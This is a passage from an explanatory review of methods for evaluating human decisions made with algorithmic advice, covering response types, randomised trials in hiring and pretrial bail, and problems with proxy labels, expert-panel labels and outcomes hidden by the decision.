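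People seem to use aids inefficiently across different tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* repeated the comparison with people looking for knives in X-ray images of luggage, helped by a 93% reliable aid. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people again made very inefficient use of an aid, and according to the paper, the same result has been found in visual search, target detection and numerical estimation. A designer can therefore reasonably expect reviewers to gain less from a verdict than they could. This is a weaker expectation than that they will move their cutoffs by half the ideal distance or have the same r.

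Even the broad pattern has exceptions. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, reports that 132 people sorting noisy photographs were nearly as accurate as if they had always picked the right answer when either they or the model had it. The paper suggests three reasons: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, they had to state their confidence, and they learned the correct answer after every image. Feedback can't be enough by itself, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants also got it every time. Familiarity with the task may matter more, in which case an r fitted to photographs of everyday objects would be a poor guide to unfamiliar medical images.

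There is also direct evidence that r changes with the model. Tejeda and colleagues used three classifiers on the same images, and people followed the more accurate ones more often, even at the same levels of confidence. A value of r fitted to one classifier would therefore underestimate how often people follow a better one, so h1 would probably need to be fitted again after a model upgrade. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and report a clear improvement in discrimination with the two better aids.

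People also differ in how they respond to advice. *Decoding AI's Nudge* found that immediate advice moved people who scored as reflective on a short reasoning test more than those who scored as intuitive. *Mix and Match* accounts for such differences by modelling reviewers as a mixture of a few types, each with its own way of using advice. Modelling a single average reviewer can be misleading even for estimating average accuracy. A reviewer with the average cutoffs and average discriminability of Bartlett and McCarley's participants would be right about 92% or 93% of the time, but the participants were right 90% of the time. This is probably because some of them barely used the aid, which the averages hide.

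None of these fits involves a current language model. The advice came from a simulated aid, a classifier built from decision trees or an image network, and none of it included a written argument. The nearest equivalent is Kong and colleagues' analysis of ChatBench, which covers two older language models. The workers did worse than a simple rule with GPT-4o but better than the same rule with Llama, so a fit for one model may not transfer to another. To predict how reviewers respond to a language model's arguments, h1 would need a measure of how convincing each argument is.

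When the classifier changes, a designer may be able to keep part of the fitted model. If reviewers judge the same kind of case as before, their unaided weights w or their discriminability d may still apply, and the designer only has to re-estimate δ or the two cutoffs. Li and colleagues' results with small training sets suggest that a few decisions per person may be enough for this. But those decisions have to come from reviewers using the new display, so a trial with real users is still necessary.

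## Models that compare two potential decisions for each case

A trial with real users can also answer the main question without a model of how the reviewer thinks. Statisticians who test a drug treat each patient as having two possible outcomes, one with the drug and one without. Researchers can likewise treat each case as having two potential decisions, the one the reviewer would make with the model output and the one they would make without it. The effect of the output on that case is the difference between the two decisions. This definition is the same however the reviewer reaches each decision.

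Only one of the two decisions occurs in each case, so nobody can observe the model's effect on a single case. A trial compares averages instead. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer makes 120 errors alone and 96 with the model. A trial could estimate both totals, but not how many of the 120 errors the model prevented. The model may have prevented 24 and caused no new ones, or prevented all 120 and caused 96 in other cases.

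### Whether a recommendation appears, and which one

Two papers use the same symbols for different potential decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) indexes decisions by whether the reviewer sees a recommendation, so D(1) is the decision with one and D(0) is the decision without one. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) indexes decisions by which recommendation the reviewer sees (0, 1 or none), so D(0) is the decision when the algorithm recommends 0.

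The second notation can express the first, so the table uses it throughout. As before, m is the verdict the model actually gives.

| Decision on a case | Here | Ben-Michael and colleagues | McLaughlin and Spiess |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no recommendation | D(none) | D(0) | D(∅) |
| With the model's actual verdict | D(m) | D(1) | D(R) |
| If advised to answer 0 | D(0) | not defined | D(0) |
| If advised to answer 1 | D(1) | not defined | D(1) |

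The unaided rule h0 is the average of D(none) over repeated decisions on the same evidence, and the aided rule h1 is the average of D(m). A trial that shows the model's verdict on some cases and hides it on others therefore measures both rules. It doesn't measure what the reviewer would have decided if the model had given the opposite verdict, which a designer would want to know before replacing the model.

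The second notation extends to scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, defines algorithmic sensitivity as the average effect of showing a more favourable prediction instead of a less favourable one for the same applicant. This comparison needs no correct label, which suits admissions because people may never agree on who should have been admitted.

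McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish a decision under "none" from the decision of a reviewer who has no algorithm at all, written D(never) below, because a reviewer whose software usually gives advice may take the absence of advice as a sign that the case is unusual, or may have learned something from earlier advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,096 people made a prediction on each case before the software either gave advice or gave none. Among people who got selective advice, 62% of these first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, compared with 52% among people who never got any advice.

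### What a trial has to assume

Let z be 1 if the reviewer sees the verdict on a case and 0 if not. To compare D(m) with D(none), Ben-Michael and colleagues rely on four conditions:

- Consistency: the recorded decision is D(m) if z = 1 and D(none) if z = 0. This fails if "shown" covers several different displays, for example because the software adds an explanation on some days.
- Unconfounded display: among cases with the same x, z is independent of m, of both potential decisions and of the correct label. Tossing a coin for each case guarantees this.
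- Overlap: 0 < P(z = 1 | x) < 1, so every kind of case has some chance of either condition.
- No interference: D_i(z_1, …, z_n) = D_i(z_i). The decision on case i depends on the display for case i and not on the displays for other cases.

The second condition matters most when nobody randomises which cases are reviewed with the model. If half of all cases are easy, reviewers might err on 5% of them without the model and 4% with it. On the other half, which are hard, they might err on 25% without it and 20% with it. Assigning the model by coin toss would then give overall error rates of about 15% without it and 12% with it. But if reviewers open the model's verdict only on hard cases, the recorded error rates will be 5% without it and 20% with it, so the model will appear to increase errors even though it reduces them in both groups.

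All four conditions concern the display, not how the reviewer decides, so the reviewer may use any private evidence u, and the researchers don't have to observe it. If every case has a known correct label, the difference in average cost between the two groups estimates R(h1) − R(h0).

When the decision can affect the outcome, as in the bail trial they analyse, Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that displaying the algorithm's recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. This would fail if a judge told an arrestee what the algorithm had recommended and the arrestee behaved differently as a result. McLaughlin and Spiess, who call the same assumption exclusion, note that it also fails if a recommendation changes how someone carries out a decision, such as how much effort they put in.

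The no-interference condition is the hardest to defend, because the same reviewer usually handles many cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to recommendations as they appear on a larger share of cases. A trial that shows them on half the cases would then measure the judge's response at that share, but a court that adopts the tool will show them on every case.

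Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, replace this condition with a weaker one, partial interference, under which a decision may depend on everything the same reviewer has seen so far but not on what other reviewers see. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use.

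Another way to avoid the problem is to randomise reviewers instead of cases, so that each reviewer works under one condition throughout. The measured effect then includes any carry-over from case to case. But such a trial needs many reviewers, and a court may have only a few judges.

### Eight ways to respond

With two possible decisions and three possible displays, there are eight ways to respond to a case. McLaughlin and Spiess sort them into four types:

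| Advised 0 | No advice | Advised 1 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores advice, always 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Ignores advice, always 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Follows advice, otherwise 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Follows advice, otherwise 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Defies advice, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Defies advice, otherwise 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Changes to 1 on any advice |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Changes to 0 on any advice |

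The type depends on both the reviewer and the case. For example, a manager may ignore advice about engineers, whom she knows how to judge, but follow advice about salespeople.

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume monotonicity:

D(0) ≤ D(none) ≤ D(1)

Under monotonicity, advice to answer 1 can change a 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0, and advice to answer 0 can change a 1 to a 0 but never a 0 to a 1. This leaves the first four rows of the table. Each remaining response can be described by what the reviewer would decide without advice and whether they follow advice on this case. For yes-or-no decisions, monotonicity is equivalent to Donahue and colleagues' condition that a reviewer who already agrees with the model never changes their answer after seeing its advice.

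Monotonicity lets researchers work out how common each type is. Suppose a trial randomly assigns the recommendation for one kind of case, and reviewers answer 1 on 20% of cases when advised to answer 0, on 50% with no advice, and on 70% when advised to answer 1. Only the "always 1" type gets a 1 against advice, so it makes up 20% of cases. In another 30%, reviewers follow advice but would answer 1 without it. In 20%, they follow advice but would answer 0 without it, and in the remaining 30% they always answer 0.

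Without monotonicity, the same three percentages are consistent with other mixtures. For example, reviewers might follow advice on 60% of cases, rather than 50%, and defy it on 10%. The trial's results would be the same under both mixtures, although in the second, good advice does harm on the cases where reviewers defy it.

### Reviewers who go against advice

A manager who resents being told what to do could plausibly be a defier. She might reject an applicant she would otherwise have hired, because the algorithm recommends hiring and she suspects that it favours conventional CVs. The behaviour in the last two rows of the table is also possible. If software shows messages only for problem cases, any message, even "approve", may make a reviewer more cautious.

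A careful reviewer can have good reason to defy a reasonable algorithm, though McLaughlin and Spiess consider defiance counter-intuitive and read monotonicity partly as a limit on which algorithms a designer would sensibly use. In the invented population that illustrated the theorem of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, the ideal reviewer defies the verdicts of a model with a threshold of one half whenever the reviewer's own belief is high. The clinicians who first agreed with the model and then changed their answer may also have been defying it, though some may only have had second thoughts.

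### Following the advice outright, and departing from it

McLaughlin and Spiess use potential decisions to study which recommendations an algorithm should give when a person makes the final decision. Let r be the algorithm's recommendation on a case, or "none" if it gives no recommendation, and let D = D(r) be the person's resulting decision. The designer wants to minimise the average loss E[ L(y, D) ].

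Now imagine a reviewer who follows every recommendation and otherwise decides as if the algorithm did not exist. Let T be the cost of that reviewer's decision on a case:

T = L(y, r) when r is 0 or 1, and T = L(y, D(never)) when r is none.

Adding and subtracting T splits the objective in two:

E[ L(y, D) ] = E[ T ] + E[ L(y, D) − T ]

McLaughlin and Spiess call the first term the triage effect. It equals the system loss of a deferral pipeline, so a designer can estimate it from past unaided decisions and the correct labels for those cases. The second term is the response effect, the gain or loss from the reviewer's departures from that pipeline. It includes any change in how the reviewer decides when the algorithm gives no recommendation, and a designer can't estimate it without knowing how reviewers respond to the algorithm.

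If the algorithm gives a recommendation on every case, the first term is R(m) and the second is R(h1) − R(m).

Under monotonicity, advice to answer 1 changes the decision only on cases where the reviewer follows advice and would otherwise answer 0. If the types don't depend on the algorithm, recommending 1 for a given x is better than making no recommendation when the share of positives among those cases with that x exceeds c0 / (c0 + c1). This is the usual threshold for a model's prediction, but an algorithm trained for its own accuracy applies it to all cases with that x, including those on which the reviewer would ignore the advice.

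### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in a pre-registered online experiment. The 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire each of 25 hypothetical applicants. The participant knew the applicant's role, and the algorithm used the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Participants could consult an explanation of their algorithm and a chart showing which combinations of role and type made a good applicant. They had a chance of a $2 bonus for correct decisions but never learned which decisions were correct.

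The figures in the paper fit the pool below, in which each type has two applicants for Engineering, two for Sales and one for Communications. The last four columns show what each algorithm recommended.

| Type | Engineering | Sales | Communications | Predictive | Complementary | Triage | Complementary Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | bad | bad | reject | reject | reject | reject |
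| B, C | good | good | bad | hire | hire | none | none |
| D | good | good | good | hire | hire | hire | hire |
| E | good | bad | good | hire | reject | hire | reject |

The Predictive algorithm gives the most accurate recommendation for each type of applicant. The Complementary algorithm is designed on the assumption that participants will hire every engineer whatever it recommends, so its recommendation depends only on the other applicants. The two algorithms differ on type E, where three of the five applicants are good. Predictive therefore recommends hiring type E applicants. Complementary recommends rejecting them, because two of the good applicants are engineers, whom participants would hire anyway, and only one of the three non-engineers is good. The two Triage algorithms also withhold recommendations where participants should do well on their own.

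About 240 people worked with each algorithm, and about 120 in a control group worked without one. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The column for advice followed outright is calculated from the pool above, with the control group's decisions used where the algorithm makes no recommendation. An ideal reviewer makes the best use of the role and the recommendation.

| Group | Advice followed outright | Participants | Response effect | Ideal reviewer |
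|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | | 69.5 | | 76 |
| Predictive | 76.0 | 76.2 | +0.2 | 84 |
| Complementary | 72.0 | 81.6 | +9.6 | 92 |
| Triage | 74.6 | 78.8 | +4.2 | 92 |
| Complementary Triage | 70.6 | 80.1 | +9.5 | 96 |

The Predictive algorithm gives the best results if people follow it outright, but its users did worst of the four assisted groups. The other three groups achieved complementarity, meaning they beat both the control group and the 76% the best algorithm could achieve alone. The difference between Complementary and Complementary Triage could easily be due to chance. Complementary Triage is better in theory, but McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its complexity hurt participants' performance.

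Participants using Predictive departed from its advice on 19.7% of decisions. Their accuracy barely differed from the algorithm's, so these departures were right about as often as wrong. Participants using Complementary departed from its advice on 25.6% of decisions and were 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the algorithm. About 18 in every 100 decisions therefore corrected a wrong recommendation, and about 8 overrode a correct one. Many of the corrections must have involved engineers of types A and E, because the algorithm recommended rejecting them and participants could see they were good.

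Understanding the algorithm seems to matter. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 585 correctly answered every question about how their algorithm worked. Only this group did better with the three complementary designs than with Predictive. But people answered these questions after receiving their algorithm, so comparisons within this group are no longer randomised, and those who understood a complicated algorithm may have been more able.

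The designer's task is also easier in the experiment than it would be in most workplaces, because McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what participants knew and where the algorithm could add to it. A hospital rarely knows what information its doctors have about a patient that the software lacks.

### Why advice fails, and what another model would do

Critics can object that a comparison of averages explains very little. If a trial finds no difference between aided and unaided reviewers, the hospital doesn't learn why, or whether a different model would have helped. Wang and Baiocchi similarly warn that a null result may mean only that a tool delivers its help badly.

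Response types partly address this objection. Suppose a model recommends 1 on 100 cases where the reviewer would otherwise answer 0. The number of errors stays the same if the reviewer ignores all the advice, and also if the reviewer follows it on 40 cases, 20 positive and 20 negative. Under monotonicity, a trial can distinguish these situations, because the reviewer answers 1 on none of the cases in the first and on 40 in the second. Better recommendations could help a reviewer who follows them on the wrong cases, but not one who ignores them all.

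Predicting the effect of a different algorithm requires stronger assumptions. McLaughlin and Spiess first consider a designer who has only unaided decisions and correct labels. With equal costs, their method recommends 1 for a given x if most of the cases that reviewers decided as 0 were positive, and 0 if most of the cases they decided as 1 were negative. If neither holds, it makes no recommendation, and if both hold, it picks the recommendation with the larger gain. They prove that this method gives the best guaranteed result under monotonicity and two further conditions. Reviewers must be at least as likely to follow advice where they would have been wrong as where they would have been right, and the decisions they make without following advice must be no worse than before.

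The method recommends hiring type E applicants, as Predictive does, because 53% of those the control group rejected were good. By the paper's formula, it would switch to recommending rejection, which was more successful, only if the designer assumed that people were about four times as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would otherwise be right. The designer can't check that assumption using unaided decisions.

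The second method uses a trial of several algorithms. For each x, the designer adopts the recommendation shown to the group that was most accurate on that x. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this gives the best combination of the tested recommendations under invariance, their assumption that people respond to a given recommendation in the same way whichever algorithm it comes from.

The paper's own results cast doubt on invariance. Applied to the hiring data, the method selects exactly the recommendations of the Triage algorithm. If invariance held, Triage should do at least as well as Complementary, because the method could also have selected Complementary's recommendations. But participants were right 78.8% of the time with Triage and 81.6% with Complementary. The gap is more than two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

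Even an ideal reviewer would violate invariance in this experiment. The Complementary algorithm recommends hiring three Communications applicants, of whom only one is good, so the reviewer should reject its advice to hire a Communications applicant. The Triage algorithm recommends hiring two, and both are good, so the reviewer should follow the same advice. The role and the recommendation are the same in both cases, but the recommendation carries different information because the algorithms give it to different types of applicants.

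McLaughlin and Spiess recognise this problem in general terms and compare it to interference between cases. The problem also arises when a designer keeps the same model but lowers the threshold t, because a verdict of 1 is then weaker evidence that the label is 1. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the second method as the first step in a series of experiments. An algorithm chosen this way is therefore a candidate for the next trial, and its predicted accuracy is provisional until reviewers have used it.

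## Whether the correct answer is defined and observed

A trial that randomly shows or hides the model's verdict can estimate R(h1) and R(h0) only if the researchers know the correct label y for every case. In many of the experiments described so far, they knew y because they had made the cases themselves, such as images of coloured dots or hypothetical job applicants. In courts and hospitals, researchers have to take y from records. Those records may contain only a substitute for what matters, or another person's opinion, and sometimes the reviewer's own decision hides or changes the outcome.

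### Labels that stand in for something else

A judge who sets bail wants to know whether a person will commit a crime if released. Courts can't observe every crime, so researchers count arrests. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial in four Utah counties where judges decided on bail with or without an algorithm's risk scores. In that trial, "new criminal activity" means that police arrested or cited the person for an offence that can lead to jail. Someone who commits a crime that the police never solve gets y = 0, and someone arrested by mistake gets y = 1.

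Time in jail distorts the label further, because by definition nobody can have new criminal activity while in jail. Someone a judge decides to release may still be held by immigration authorities or jailed over earlier charges, and can therefore get y = 0 without having had a chance to offend.

A stand-in label distorts the results of all four approaches, because each computes risk from the same y. The distortion is worst when the reviewer knows something about crime that arrests don't capture. Suppose a judge has good reason to think that a man is violent at home, but his family never calls the police. Setting bail may be right, but it counts as a false alarm. A model built to predict arrests doesn't have this disadvantage. The Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* describes the goal of the score used in Utah and Wisconsin as ranking the risk that a released person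 will miss court or be re-arrested.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) list proxy outcomes among the things designers overlook when they focus on predictive accuracy. They argue that accurate models often fail to help the people they are meant to serve.

### Labels that come from other people's judgements

Some labels are themselves human decisions. In the Utah trial, "failure to appear" means the court issued a warrant after a missed court date, so the label depends partly on whether the court chose to issue one. In medicine, the label often comes from a panel of experts. When Google researchers tested a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 2016, they used the majority vote of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer for each photograph.

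If a panel is wrong about some cases, an experiment scored against the panel's labels measures agreement with the panel instead of accuracy. In the invented example below, the panel is wrong about 50 of 1,000 scans. The model learned from the panel's labels, so it repeats most of the panel's mistakes.

| | Reviewer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 950 scans the panel got right | 90 | 100 |
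| Errors on the 50 scans the panel got wrong | 30 | 40 |
| True errors | 120 | 140 |
| Disagreements with the panel | 110 | 110 |

The reviewer is more accurate than the model, but the two appear equal. The reviewer was right and the panel wrong on 20 scans, and all 20 count as the reviewer's errors.

The panel's mistakes do less harm if they are unrelated to the model's or the reviewers' mistakes. If the panel is wrong at random on a share q of cases, the measured difference between two error rates is (1 − 2q) times the true difference. With q = 0.05, the measured difference would still be 90% of the true one. Shared mistakes can reverse a result, because a reviewer who starts following the model on scans where it repeats the panel's mistakes will become less accurate but appear more accurate.

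Randomising the display doesn't help, because both groups have the same faulty labels. A deferral system trained on those labels will tend to send the model the cases where it repeats the panel's mistakes. In the evidence-weighing approach, the ideal reviewer becomes the best possible predictor of the panel's labels. A model fitted only to decisions, like Li and colleagues' nudge model, can still predict what reviewers will do, but not how often they will be right.

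### Outcomes that the decision hides

Bail is a clear and important example, because over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools before trial, according to Liu and colleagues. Let the decision be 0 if the judge releases the person without requiring money and 1 if the judge sets cash bail. Let y be 1 if the person would be re-arrested after a release. A miss is a release followed by a re-arrest, and a false alarm is cash bail for someone who would not have been re-arrested.

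This setting has the problem of selective labels, because y eventually becomes known only if the judge releases the person without bail. Some people pay bail and go free, but their later behaviour doesn't show what they would have done with no money at stake.

The four approaches suffer to different degrees:

- Deferral needs a label for every past case. A designer can count the judges' misses but not their false alarms. A model trained only on released people learns from a group that judges selected as safe, partly using evidence u that the model lacks.
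- The evidence-weighing approach needs to know how the label varies with the reviewer's evidence and the model's output. For everyone who got bail, half of that information is missing.
- Models fitted to responses to advice can do without labels if they only predict decisions. The two-cutoff model can't, because it estimates the reviewer's discriminability from sensitivity and specificity.
- Comparing potential decisions also fails to give either R(h0) or R(h1), but it can still give the difference between them if the researchers randomise the display.

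### Why the difference in risk is still known

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this last point. Let M0 be the share of all cases in the unaided group that are misses, and let C0 be the share that are correct releases, meaning releases with no re-arrest. M1 and C1 are the same shares in the aided group. Researchers can calculate all four because misses and correct releases occur only among people the judge released.

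The false alarms are hidden, but everyone who would not offend is either a correct release or a false alarm. If N is the share of people who would not offend,

false alarms in the unaided group = N − C0

false alarms in the aided group = N − C1

Nobody knows N, but randomisation makes it equal on average in both groups. It therefore cancels when we subtract one risk from the other:

R(h1) − R(h0) = c1 · (M1 − M0) − c0 · (C1 − C0)

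The proof needs only the conditions for trials set out earlier.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Unaided judges release 750, of whom 150 offend. Aided judges release 740, of whom 140 offend. Both sets of judges therefore make 600 correct releases. The table shows the total errors for three possible values of N, including the lowest and highest that fit these counts.

| People in each group who would not offend | Unaided errors | Aided errors | Difference |
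|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 140 | 10 |
| 700 | 250 | 240 | 10 |
| 850 | 400 | 390 | 10 |

The unaided error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, but the aided rate is always 1 percentage point lower. This is augmentation however misses are weighted against false alarms, because both groups raise the same number of false alarms and the aided judges make fewer misses.

Inferring false alarms instead of counting them makes the estimate less precise. One group may by chance contain more people who would not offend, and this imbalance would appear in the estimate as a difference in false alarms. In the example, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so a trial of this size couldn't distinguish a 1-point improvement from no effect. Detecting that improvement 80% of the time would take about 170,000 cases. If N were 700 and researchers could see every label,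 about 58,000 would be enough.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm there, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person or set cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court made the recommendation available in a randomly selected half of first hearings.

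The analysis published in September 2025 covers interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The counts below come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Release | Bail | 195 | 162 |
| Bail | Release | 89 | 70 |
| Bail | Bail | 149 | 173 |
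| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Judges agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, with a standard error of 2.0 points. They released 705 people in the cases where they saw it and 705 in the cases where they didn't, so seeing it changed which people got bail but hardly changed the total.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report no significant change in the judges' error rate, misses or false alarms. They call the estimates relatively precise, but the standard error in their supplement is 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points in each direction. They calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a true difference of 5 points only 30% of the time. The result rules out a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed an improvement of 3 or 4 points, which a court might care about.

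The results of the complete trial support the same conclusion. Griffin, Danser and colleagues' (2024) summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it. It also found no significant differences in missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail. These results compare outcomes rather than error rates, so they don't directly narrow the 7-point margin.

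Prosecutors and defence lawyers also had access to the recommendation when the judge did. The trial therefore measured the effect of informing the judge and the lawyers together, which may differ from the effect of informing the judge alone. The lawyers' access also makes it harder to defend one of the trial conditions, which is that the display affects the outcome only through the judge's decision, because a defence lawyer could tell a client what the algorithm recommended. This risk was lower in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing.

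### Why the algorithm alone gets only bounds

Complementarity also requires comparing the aided judge with the algorithm. Subtracting one risk from the other still cancels N, but the algorithm's misses and correct releases are no longer fully observed. Among the 943 people in the unaided group, the algorithm recommended releasing 89 for whom the judge set bail, and nobody knows what those 89 would have done if released.

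The judge was right about all 89 if they would all have offended, and the algorithm was right about all 89 if none would have. If both kinds of error count equally, the difference between the two error rates can therefore vary by 2 × 89 / 943, or about 19 percentage points. The aided group narrows this range, because judges there gave bail to only 70 of the 948 people against the recommendation. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, so researchers can use data from both groups on people the algorithm would release, which reduces the range to at most about 15 points.

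Even so, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the algorithm alone would produce more false alarms than the judge. They found no significant difference in misses. The unaided judge does better than the algorithm if a false alarm is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. At lower ratios, including when the two errors are considered equally bad, the data don't show which is better.

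Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with a policy of never setting cash bail. This policy does better than the judge once a false alarm counts as roughly twice as bad as a miss. The data therefore favour the judge over the algorithm, without also favouring the no-bail policy over the judge, for only a narrow range of weights on the two errors.

The same method can assess a rule that no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the algorithm's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model that is now outdated, and found that it too would impose more unnecessary bail than the judge.

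Bounds are much less useful when people and algorithms disagree more often. In data on 3,521 people sentenced in Pennsylvania, judges incarcerated 27% of the sample although an algorithm predicted no re-arrest. The bounds span about 53 points when both kinds of error are weighted equally, and every interval that Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated includes zero. In Utah, judges set bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the tool and 46.1% with it, so the bounds would span about 92 points.

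Imai and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption for Utah, which is that among people with identical files, the judge's decision is unrelated to what the person would do. They can then use released people to stand in for people with similar files who got bail, and estimate each risk, including the algorithm's. The assumption is unusually plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the files that the judges saw, including the police officers' written accounts of each arrest, and used a language model to adjust for the text. It would fail if a judge remembered someone from an earlier case. It would be much harder to believe in Dane County, where judges also saw the person and heard the lawyers.

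### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers without a randomised trial have used differences between judges instead. If cases reach judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of people, and a lenient judge reveals the outcomes of many people whom a strict judge would have held. In this invented example, three judges each receive 1,000 cases:

| Judge | Released | Offended after release |
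|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 60 |
| Middle | 750 | 105 |
| Lenient | 900 | 180 |

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, start with the people lenient judges released and use an algorithm to choose some of them to hold. Suppose the algorithm holds the riskiest 150 of the 900 people the lenient judge released, and 90 of those 150 had offended. The remaining 750 account for 90 offences, compared with 105 for the middle judge at the same release rate. Every outcome in this calculation is known. But the calculation describes a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, so it can't assess an algorithm that would release people even the lenient judge held.

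Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, study cases in which judges override a recommendation. To fill in missing outcomes, they use judges with different release rates to extrapolate what would happen if a judge released more people. The result depends on how the offence rate is assumed to change as more people are released. Half of the extra 150 people released by the lenient judge offended. If half of the last 100 people would also offend, releasing everyone would lead to 230 offences. But the offence rate among the extra people released had risen from 30% in the previous step to 50% in this one, and if it kept rising at that pace, the total would be about 247.

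Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding*, calculate bounds instead. In the example, between 0 and 100 of the last 100 people would offend, so the total is between 180 and 280. With only the strict judge's records, the total is between 60 and 460. To narrow the bounds, researchers have to assume a limit on how much people who were held differ from released people with the same recorded features.

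All these uses of leniency require that cases reach judges at random and that a judge affects re-arrest only through the decision to release. The second condition fails if lenient judges also order closer supervision. Ben-Michael and colleagues add that related studies assume monotonicity across judges, meaning that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. A judge who is strict about drugs but lenient about theft would break this assumption, and the extra people a lenient judge releases would then not simply be the next riskiest.

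The trial result depends on none of this, but such a trial takes years. Leniency methods can use existing records and give some information about the error rates themselves, not only the difference between two of them. On their own, though, they don't show how the same judges would decide without the algorithm, so they can't replace a comparison of h1 with h0.

### When the decision changes the outcome

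Up to this point, the correct decision has depended only on what a person would do if released. But bail is meant to change behaviour. Imai and colleagues therefore sort people by what they would do under each decision:

| Re-arrested if released? | Re-arrested if given bail? | Group |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe |
| Yes | No | Preventable |
| No | Yes | Backlash |
| Yes | Yes | Hopeless |

If y is the outcome after release, bail counts as correct for everyone in the preventable and hopeless groups, even though it prevents nothing in the hopeless group. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail deters only about 5% of people arrested in Dane County. In the group without the tool, 27% of people were re-arrested, so bail would have deterred roughly one in six of those for whom this definition counts it as correct.

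This may also explain why the tool had no effect on crime. If bail rarely changes what people do, better bail decisions can't reduce crime much. Griffin and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and say that neither is certain. The two are hard to distinguish from the trial's results, because a judge could become much better at predicting re-arrest without any change in the number of re-arrests.

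Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only the outcome after release. With two possible decisions, though, the cancellation also works for the outcome under bail, because randomisation also equalises the number of people in each group who would be re-arrested under bail. Imai and colleagues show that the difference in risk is still known if the loss from a decision is the sum of separate losses for the two outcomes. For example, a court could add the harm of holding someone who would not have offended to the harm of any crime committed despite bail.

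The method fails if the loss depends on the combination of a person's outcomes under both decisions, as with a penalty that applies only to people in the hopeless group. Nobody sees the same person both released and given bail, so we can't tell from the data how many people are in that group.

### Data that would settle the disputes

The most useful missing evidence about the algorithm alone is the outcomes of people it would release but judges would not. The Dane County data include only 159 such people, 89 in one group and 70 in the other. A court could release a random sample of them, with supervision if necessary. With their outcomes, we could replace the bounds with an estimate, and we would learn more than from a much larger number of ordinary cases. A judge might reasonably refuse to take part, since these are people the judge wanted to hold.

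The assumptions about judges would be easier to test where judges decide from written files. In Utah, for example, a second judge could read the same files without affecting anyone's release. If the stricter judge often releases people whom the more lenient one would detain, monotonicity fails.

To measure bail's effect on behaviour, researchers would need to randomise bail itself among people for whom a judge considers either decision acceptable. This would show how much bail reduces re-arrest on average in that group, but it would provide little evidence about people whom no judge would release.

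Stand-in and panel labels need to be checked against a better measurement, at least for some cases. Researchers could compare re-arrests with victims' reports, or check panel labels against biopsies or later scans. A random sample is enough to estimate how often the label is wrong, but it has to include cases where the reviewer and the model agree with the label, because otherwise the check would miss mistakes that all three share. If no better measurement exists, a second panel that hasn't seen the model's output can at least show how much the correct answer depends on who sits on the panel.

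## Whether the reviewer knows anything the model does not

Correct labels show whether the reviewer or the model was right on a case, but not why. A reviewer who corrects the model's errors may have evidence that the model lacks, or may just be using the same inputs better than a poor model does. Training a better model on those inputs can fix the second problem but can't supply the missing evidence.

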